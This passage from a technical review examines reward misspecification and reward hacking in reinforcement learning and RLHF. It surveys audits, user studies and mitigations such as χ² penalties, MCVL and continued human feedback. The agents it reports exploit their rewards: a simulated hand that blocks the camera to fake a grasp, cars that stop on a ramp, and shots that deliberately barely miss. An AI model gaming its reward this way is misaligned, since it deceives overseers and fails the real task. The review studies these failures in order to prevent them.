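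Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this fault, called "Mirage", for their maze. It is correct everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where the agent receives more reward than at the goal. An expert almost never goes there, and a random policy rarely does. Measured on random movements, Mirage had an EPIC distance of 0.017 from the true reward, better than the 0.036 of a reward model trained on correct labels. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while those trained on the reward model scored −5.5, close to the −5.2 for the true reward. The fault showed up in the distance only when the researchers mixed expert and random movements, which took the agent past the wall and then away from the goal. Mirage's distance then rose to 0.397.

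### Conditions that restore a guarantee

A small average error limits regret if the recordings cover the states well enough. If a new policy reaches every state at most K times as often as the recordings do, the model's average error on that policy is at most K times its average error on the recordings. In the plug example, K is 1,000 for the policy that leans the plug, so the limit is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is the largest error possible. If a tenth of the recordings showed leaning plugs and the model still misjudged them, its average error on the recordings would be 0.1, and a routine test would reveal the problem.

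*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refines this for one-step decisions. It shows that the relevant error is in the predicted differences in reward between actions available in the same situation. If bad lighting makes a model overrate every action equally, the top-rated action stays the same, and training the model on differences removes this shared error from the paper's regret bounds. In a task with many steps, the same mistake can matter, because a robot might be able to raise its reward by moving into the bad lighting.

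*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds the condition that the best action is usually better than the runner-up by a clear margin. A small average error then means few wrong choices, and the guarantee is stronger when close calls are rarer. With the margin parameter at 0.5, making the squared error 10,000 times smaller lowers the upper limit on wrong choices by a factor of ten. The error covers all available actions, so a model can't keep it low by being accurate only on the popular ones.

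Another approach keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy under which the proxy has correlation r with the true reward. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true return below the base policy's. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty based on χ², which measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. For discrete outcomes, χ² is the sum of (new share)² / (old share), minus 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy.

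The guarantee follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. A change of policy can exploit the remainder only by changing which states the agent visits, and χ² limits how much it can gain that way. With all gains measured from the base policy in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

In the plug example, the recordings represent the base policy, r is 0.998, and one standard deviation is 0.5.

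| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats the plug 90% of the time | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Always leans the plug against the socket | 1.00 | 999 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Without the penalty, leaning the plug is better than seating it by 0.2, but adding the penalty makes seating better by about 1.75. The penalty for leaning stays near 2 no matter how rare the leaning images are, because 1 − r² shrinks as fast as χ² grows.

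Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. In all four, optimising the proxy alone led to a lower true reward than the base policy's, while adding the penalty allowed an improvement over the base policy. In practice, a second network has to estimate the difference in visits between the trained policy and the base policy, so the theorem's exact guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

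The right penalty depends on the correlation r, which a designer can measure only by checking the true reward on the base policy's behavior. If the base policy never succeeds, a sparse true reward is always zero and r is undefined. A policy that does succeed would reach states that the base policy never visits, which makes χ² infinite. Progress rewards are most useful when early success is this rare, so a designer who wants this guarantee first needs some successful attempts, for example from human demonstrations.

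## Experiments and audits on rewards written by people

A reward written by hand doesn't depend on training data, but the person writing it has to foresee how an agent will accumulate thousands of small rewards. Researchers have studied how often this goes wrong by auditing published rewards, watching people design new ones, and training agents on deliberately faulty rewards.

### Driving rewards that tolerate crashes

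In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of these in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, meaning they rewarded a way of driving as well as its results. Some rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight ahead. Eight of the 13 were focus papers. None of those eight separated the shaping reward from the true one, and none discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One, about a racing game, reported that the car took a worse line round the track partly because its reward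 kept it in the middle.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before driving earned less reward than staying parked. In one focus paper, a car learned to cross intersections. It received −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. For their calculation, they assumed that the crossing was about 20 metres long and took 4 seconds, that crashes happened halfway across, and that a car that never moved would reach a time limit after 20 seconds.

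| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |
| Stays still | 100 × −0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |

If a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying still earn the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835. Under this reward, a car that crashes on 16% of its trips should still set off. At the break-even point, it completes about five crossings for every crash, or 0.11 km per collision. Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 works out to about 2,000 km per collision. The collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to require that level of safety.

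Neither the choice of task nor the lack of discounting comes close to explaining the gap. Crossing an intersection is more dangerous than average driving, so the comparison is somewhat harsh. Including the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, which the calculation leaves out, only raises the distance to about 0.14 km.

Knox and colleagues could do such calculations for nine of the focus papers. This reward was one of the two most cautious, and the other tolerated a collision every 1.02 km. The remaining seven gave a higher return for driving halfway and crashing than for staying parked, although one was for the racing game, where crashes matter less.

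Rewards for progress caused much of this. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for every metre gained along the route and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. After small adjustments for speed and leaving the lane, a car that crashes after 500 metres earns 501 points, while a safe trip of 1 km earns 1,003 and staying parked earns nothing. Driving safely is still the best policy, but the audit shows that a car that can't drive safely earns more by driving until it crashes than by staying parked. It doesn't show that a well-trained car would crash.

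Turning the progress reward into potential-based shaping would not be enough to fix this reward function. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel the 500 points after a crash, but it would also cancel the 1,000 points after a safe trip. The designer would have to add a separate reward for arriving, which the function currently lacks.

Knox and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to write a progress reward. If a car is rewarded for the share of the route it covers, one that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. The researchers would prefer the second car for their own commutes.

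One argument for a small collision penalty is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, but they did not test this.

The audit is good evidence that unsafe shaping was common in autonomous driving research before 2021. Because Knox and colleagues trained no agents, it can't show how much the shaping worsened driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds too little emphasis on reward design in the field, but it cites earlier work for this point rather than making a new count.

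### What thirty designers wrote

Researchers behind eight of the focus papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had designed their most recent reward the same way. They then watched 30 people design a reward for a task with a known true score.

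In this task, called Hungry-Thirsty, an agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. It can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, but it can eat only if it isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and the agent received the matching value at every step. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and the ten whose agents performed best received a $10 bonus. Most participants were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research.

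The simplest correct reward is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly from a full model of the task, so poor training can't explain any failures. They then compared each policy's true score with the best possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behavior when food and water were in the closest corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible.

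One participant submitted this reward, which worked only when food and water were close together:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step without ever eating. When the food is 9 steps away, the longest distance on this participant's grid, an agent that arrives without getting thirsty can eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, which earns it roughly 5 more than drinking would have. It then loses about 5 by walking back thirsty for 9 steps. Even a successful trip therefore earns about the same as staying at the water, and on 61% of trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. When the food is only 3 steps away, the agent loses less than 2 on the walk back and 73% of trips succeed, so it does better by going to eat.

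This is a level reward for a subgoal, and it fails in the same way as the reward for holding a plug beside its socket. The participants' comments help explain why this mistake is so easy to make. Most (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. The ranking in the table is reasonable, since it is better for the agent to be hungry than to be hungry and thirsty, but the mistake is to reward that improvement at every step.

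Booth and colleagues also asked whether a reward that works with one learning algorithm works with others. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents collected during training. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking. Correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

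They then took 107 rewards that participants had tried and compared four algorithms. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, one reward gave a total true score of 232,055 over 5,000 episodes with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 new agents for each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, or 28 and 3 well-fed steps per episode. Choosing the most extreme case had exaggerated the difference, but it was still large. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score itself.

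Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it suits the algorithm and settings its designer used but does worse than another reward across a wider range of them. They report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, but they used a looser test to get this figure. A participant counted if any other reward they had tried beat their final choice by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. Someone who tried four rewards could therefore fail in any of nine comparisons, and the test didn't include the algorithm settings the participant had chosen. The large computational experiments are better evidence that rewards transfer poorly.

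The study shows that trained people readily write harmful progress rewards even when they don't need progress rewards at all, and it identifies a likely cause. It doesn't give a failure rate for professional projects, because it covered one small task and people had only an hour.

A later paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), proposes a score to help reward designers and tests it on the same task. The score compares a person's ranking of sample attempts with a reward's ranking of the same attempts. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score as long as the attempts share the same distribution of starting states. In a study with 11 practitioners, those with access to the score selected rewards that trained good policies 41% more often. However, they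 were choosing between existing rewards, which is easier than writing one. The score also depends on the sample, so it can't reveal an exploit that none of the attempts contains.

### More capable agents on the same wrong reward

A designer who tests a reward with a weak agent may see no problem because the agent isn't yet good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this by writing nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks and varying the agents' abilities. They did this mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

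In one traffic task, the agent controls cars trying to join a busy highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the training reward replaced journey time with the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp.

Suppose the reward is the average speed of 20 cars, with 19 on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows every car to 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If the ramp car stops and the others continue at 20, the average is 19, so the reward is higher even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

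The change from merging to stopping came suddenly as networks grew. The reward used in training jumped and the true reward dropped, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues found such sudden drops for four of the nine rewards:

| Task | Wrong rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
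| Pandemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and can shoot enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded it for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so the wrong reward did no harm as ability increased. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level and let them keep collecting the survival reward.

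With the other wrong reward for this game, which penalised jerky movement too little, training time mattered more than network size. The true reward at first rose along with the training reward but fell with further training, so someone who stopped early would have thought the training reward was fine.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they describe in detail did poorly on at least one task. Checking whether the wrong reward correlated with the true one was not a reliable test either. The correlation was negative for the highway merge but clearly positive in other cases where the true reward still fell.

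These experiments can isolate the effect of an agent's ability because the reward stays the same while the agent changes. They are weaker evidence of how often progress rewards fail, because the researchers chose the errors and most of the nine rewards weighted competing aims wrongly or left something out. The reward for average speed comes closest to a progress reward because it treats movement as a sign that people are getting where they want to go.

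The network sizes at which behavior changed are also specific to small agents from several years ago. Laidlaw and colleagues later ran experiments on similar tasks, but they compared training methods rather than agents of different abilities.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems where a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward after seeing the results. The benchmarks score these policies with rewards written by people. For simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two reviewers judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written controllers, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, both earned about as much as the learned policies on walking and crawling tasks.

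The robot that rocked in place is stronger evidence than the unnatural walking, because it scored well without travelling anywhere. The unnatural movement may still count as walking, and both reviewers were members of the research team. In another simulated task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study confirms that current benchmark rewards have exploitable faults, but it didn't test the finding about sudden drops because it didn't vary the agents' abilities.

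### Rejecting experience that looks harmful

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, leave a faulty reward in place and try to stop the agent from learning to exploit it. Their method, MCVL, first trains the agent on data that contain no exploits. The agent learns to predict the reward for each move and the return that will follow. MCVL then checks new experience before the agent can learn from it:

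1. The agent makes a move and receives a reward that differs clearly from its prediction.
2. MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, but only one of them learns from the new move.
3. It estimates the return of each resulting policy using the agent's current predictions, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. If learning from the move lowers the estimated return, MCVL discards the move. Otherwise the agent adds it to its training data.

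In a task called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward. A faulty cell at the bottom gives the agent 5 points each time it steps there, but to collect them repeatedly it also has to push the box down, and an ordinary learner does so. An agent using MCVL predicts what would happen if it learned from the 5 points. It gives the resulting policy a low score because that policy would push the box down, and its earlier training taught it that pushing the box up is good.

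Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. In all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited faults in the reward, such as a hidden button that gave one robot arm 50 points. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

When the researchers removed the comparison between two future policies and kept using the reward predictions learned from the clean data, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This approach failed when the predictions contained errors. In one grid task, a shortcut to the goal carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and without the comparison the agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

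MCVL depends heavily on clean starting data. In Box Moving, 300 steps of training in a version without the faulty cell protected every run, but without that training the agents exploited the fault just as ordinary agents did. For the grid tasks, the researchers had to build versions without the exploit, which requires knowing what the exploit is. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faults. Most tests also used the real simulator to predict what each policy would do. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only when its simulator tracked which tomatoes were really watered.

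If each estimated return is within ε of the true return, accepting a move can make the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than the one trained without it. This guarantee covers only a single comparison, so small losses could still build up over many accepted moves.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a penalty like the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, which keeps an agent close to a trusted policy. They asked whether any penalty strength would rank the truly best policy above both the trusted one and the one that exploits the fault. In a diamond-collecting grid task, no strength did so in any of the ten runs. In the task with the supervisor, some strength did in 40% to 100% of the runs, depending on how they measured the difference between policies and how the policies chose actions.

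MCVL suits faults that an agent discovers later, such as a hidden button or a broken sensor. A bad progress reward is usually there from the first step, so the agent would learn to value it from the starting data. In Pokémon Red, for example, even honest play earns the healing reward, so the agent's predictions would favour a policy that heals more often. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of Coast Runners, where MCVL won't reject a policy that circles to hit targets if the reward predictor already predicts high reward for hitting them. They therefore describe their method as a complement to better reward design, including potential-based shaping.

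## Experiments with rewards learned from human comparisons

Most designers in the Hungry-Thirsty study ranked the agent's states sensibly but often chose reward values whose totals favored the wrong behavior. Alternatively, people can supply only the ranking. They watch two short clips of an agent and pick the better one, and a model learns rewards that would explain their choices. The agent then trains on those rewards, so it can exploit the model's errors.

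### From choices to rewards

In early systems such as TAMER, people scored an agent's actions directly (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The main reference for learning from comparisons is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them.

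Each clip lasts one to two seconds. A neural network, the *reward model*, assigns a reward to every step, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the totals for two clips into the probability that a person prefers clip A:

P(A preferred) = e^(total of A) / (e^(total of A) + e^(total of B))

Suppose the rewards add up to 2 for a clip in which a robot lines up its plug with the socket, and to 1 for a clip in which it drops the plug. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, that a person picks the first clip. If the person does, training pushes the two totals slightly further apart. If the person picks the second, training moves them the other way almost three times as strongly, because the predicted probability of that choice was only 0.27. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes 0.73 to 0.71.

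Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts and learns from the reward model's current rewards.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, and people compare them.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, which changes the agent's rewards.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

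### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known true score, which they used to measure results but hid from the agents that learned from comparisons. On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true score. Comparisons by people were between half and fully as useful as those a program made from the true score, except on the task with a four-legged "ant". There, people's comparisons worked better, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot standing upright. However, each robot task had only one run with human labels.

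Agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons generated by a program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the learned reward gives credit earlier, for behavior that usually leads to a high score. But in the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration could also explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence that learned rewards are better shaped.

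Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 comparisons generated by a program, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, but remained behind in Breakout and Space Invaders. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent failed to finish the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the true score with the same algorithm. An agent early in training rarely overtakes another car by chance, but people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so their choices acted as a shaping reward.

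The method also worked on a task with no existing score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips and got a less elegant flip.

### Endless rallies and a false grasp

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on comparisons collected only at the start of training. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

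A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so early clips contain much more evidence that missing is bad than that scoring is good. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behavior later changed. The agent then did well on that part without achieving the full goal. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, includes the resulting rallies but omits the fact that all the comparisons came from the start of training, a detail that would help readers avoid the problem.

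Another well-known failure came from errors in the human comparisons themselves. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing clips preferred this behavior because it looked like a grasp. The reward model could therefore have predicted their choices perfectly and still rewarded the wrong behavior. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

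### Adding demonstrations

If an agent never makes progress, all its clips show failure, and comparing them gives the reward model little information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore started with three to nine recorded episodes of an expert playing each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then trained for 50 million steps using rewards from a model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true score. Some versions added automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip from the expert above one from the early agent.

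The demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert wasn't very good at the game. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since given the combination of demonstrations and comparisons a theoretical basis by proving an upper limit on how much return an agent loses while learning from comparisons. The limit approaches zero as the number of expert demonstrations grows.

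The table shows average scores for agents that used demonstrations, all 6,800 comparisons and the automatic comparisons. It also shows average scores for the same algorithm trained on demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Learned reward | True score as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
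| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues point out that this comparison puts the learned rewards at a disadvantage, because the labeled clips covered less than 1% of the agent's steps. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. The agents never learned to surface. Surfacing with a full load of divers is worth far more than shooting an enemy, but the program's error-free comparisons showed only which clip was better, so a clip worth 100 points beat one worth 10 just as a clip worth 11 did. The researchers had also replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, which was outweighed by the extra time for shooting that the agents gained by staying underwater.

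### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose dramatically over time while the true score collapsed.

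The entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* describe what the agents were doing:

- In Hero, the agent received reward for shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward for picking up a key came too early, and the agent collected it with a movement that didn't pick up the key.
- In Private Eye, the agent received reward for actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't.

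Ibarz and colleagues attribute this failure, an example of the error–regret mismatch in a real training run, to imprecise timing of the learned reward. Suppose hitting a spider is worth 1 point, and the reward model gives 0.5 for a well-aimed shot and 0.5 for the hit a few frames later. Every clip containing both gets the correct total, so comparisons of such clips don't correct the model. But ten near misses earn 5 points, and the spider is still there for the next shot. Like the healing reward in Pokémon Red, the reward for a good shot has no matching deduction when the shot misses. The model could learn that deduction from clips of near misses, but the first agent probably produced too few of them.

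### What a short clip leaves out

Christiano and colleagues told the people comparing clips to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and, for Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions suit the Bradley–Terry formula, which adds up only the rewards inside each clip. But they work poorly for judging progress, because a plug touching the rim of a socket looks equally promising whether it is about to slide in or has jammed.

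Longer clips provide more context but take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, so they used the shortest clips that people could evaluate efficiently.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question whether people judge clips by the sum of their rewards. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it contains no collision, but most people would prefer the second.

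Their alternative is to assume that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which here means how far the behavior in the clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When outcomes aren't random,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the optimal value function, as before. Suppose a plug has jammed, each step gives a reward of −1, and the quickest solution takes six steps and begins with pulling the plug back. One clip shows the first two steps of this solution, and another shows the robot holding the jammed plug in place for two steps.

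| Clip | Sum of rewards | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls back to realign | −2 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| Holds the plug in place | −2 | −6 | −6 | 2 |

The sums are equal, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. If negative regret replaces the sums, the formula predicts that people will choose the clip in which the robot pulls back 88% of the time. This prediction assumes that people can tell the plug has jammed. Someone who can't would probably prefer the clip in which the plug stays close to the socket.

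Knox and colleagues tested both models on a simulated delivery task in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to a destination while avoiding sheep and roadblocks. After learning the rules and the value of each event, 50 people made 1,812 usable comparisons. Regret predicted their choices modestly better than summed reward, with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Random guessing would score 0.69. These errors are roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

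The two models also led to different policies, mainly when data were scarce. With about 180 comparisons or more, both always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, that model did worse than moving at random.

Comparing the total rewards of two clips of the same length can't show whether an agent should try to end an episode. Adding 2 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But in a task where each step has a reward of -1, the agent would now receive +1 per step. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the best policy is then to never reach it. A robot could therefore learn to hover beside the socket even though people had labelled every clip correctly.

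Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, although they said they did so because endings give the agent information about the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often use fixed-length episodes. In their grid tasks, which could end early, the summed-reward model performed extremely poorly without a workaround.

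*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studies what happens when people judge by regret but the reward model assumes they judge by the sum of rewards, a mistake that is probably common. The negative of regret is the sum of rewards plus V*(end) − V*(start), which is potential-based shaping without a discount factor. By Ng and colleagues' theorem, the learned reward therefore has the same best policies as the true one, as long as the theorem's other conditions hold and the environment stays the same. This remains true if people misjudge how promising a situation is, provided they subtract the value of the starting point as consistently as they add the value of the end.

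Regret is harder to use because the optimal values depend on the reward that the model is still learning. Knox and colleagues approximated them on a small grid, using a set of policies prepared in advance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on it.

### Does continued feedback solve the problem?

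The standard remedy for these failures is to keep collecting comparisons while the agent trains. For example, once an agent starts shooting at spiders and narrowly missing, people compare clips of these shots and mark them as no better than doing nothing, and the learned reward for near misses disappears. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends this remedy, but also calls reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

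The Atari experiments largely support continued feedback as a remedy. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continued feedback, the true score sometimes fell while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but these drops were temporary. A temporary drop is tolerable in a video game, but it matters more if a robot could break things or if training stops during the drop.

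How quickly people can correct the learned reward depends on how often they are still comparing clips. Ibarz and colleagues reduced the rate from roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at the beginning of training to about 5 at the end. If an agent discovers an exploit late and uses it in a tenth of its clips, only about one comparison per 100,000 steps will show it.

Continued feedback can't correct a mistake that people keep making. When contractors made the comparisons instead of a program that used the true score, the agent did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, even though the contractors kept labelling clips throughout training. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball go, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips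 in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues say this created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour.

These results qualify the claim that hacking persisted only with frozen models. An agent that drops the ball to get another easy hit does what the labels reward but still fails at the game. Each game had only one run for each amount of human feedback. The contractors also mislabelled 5–10% of clips, which partly explains the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge. Errors at that rate had little effect in the other games, so they don't explain the failures in Pong and Breakout.

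The Atari agents were also weak by current standards, and Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a more capable agent may find faults that a weaker one missed. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that sampling-based control, which chooses actions by comparing the predicted rewards of many candidate sequences, exploits rewards learned from human preferences. Such an agent doesn't need a long training run to find a fault, so people may have less time to correct it.

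Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same pattern in language models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. The preference model's score rose continuously, while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. To provide continued feedback without people, they had a second language model periodically look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour and write penalties for them during training. This allowed longer training and gave better results on the outside benchmarks. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on examples of the habits they had found, but the penalties still helped.

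## How progress is learned from video and how the estimates are tested

Comparing clips takes people's time for every new task. Labels from videos of successful attempts take less work, because a model can learn from the order of the frames without anyone judging them. Most current methods build on this idea, which also causes their most common fault. A model can learn how much time has passed instead of how much of the task is done.

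### Labels from elapsed time

The simplest label is the fraction of a successful recording that has gone by:

progress = (time now − start) / (time of completion − start)

If a robot takes 10 seconds to seat a plug, the image at 4 seconds gets the label 0.4. A neural network receives the image, usually with a written instruction, and is trained to predict the label. *Event2Reward* labels about 20,000 hours of robot and human video this way, far more than people could score by hand.

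Ranking methods learn from the order of frames instead of numeric progress labels. They take two frames from the same successful video and train the model to score the later one higher. Slow and fast demonstrations therefore no longer assign different target values to the same image. But if the robot pauses, the model is still trained to score each frame of the pause higher than the one before.

Elapsed-time labels can disagree a lot. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, studied robots that fold T-shirts. Flattening the shirt takes much longer in some recordings than in others, so the same flat shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. To fix this, people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. Each stage then gets a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to the average share of time it takes across all the recordings:

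progress = shares of all earlier stages + share of this stage × fraction of this stage's time elapsed

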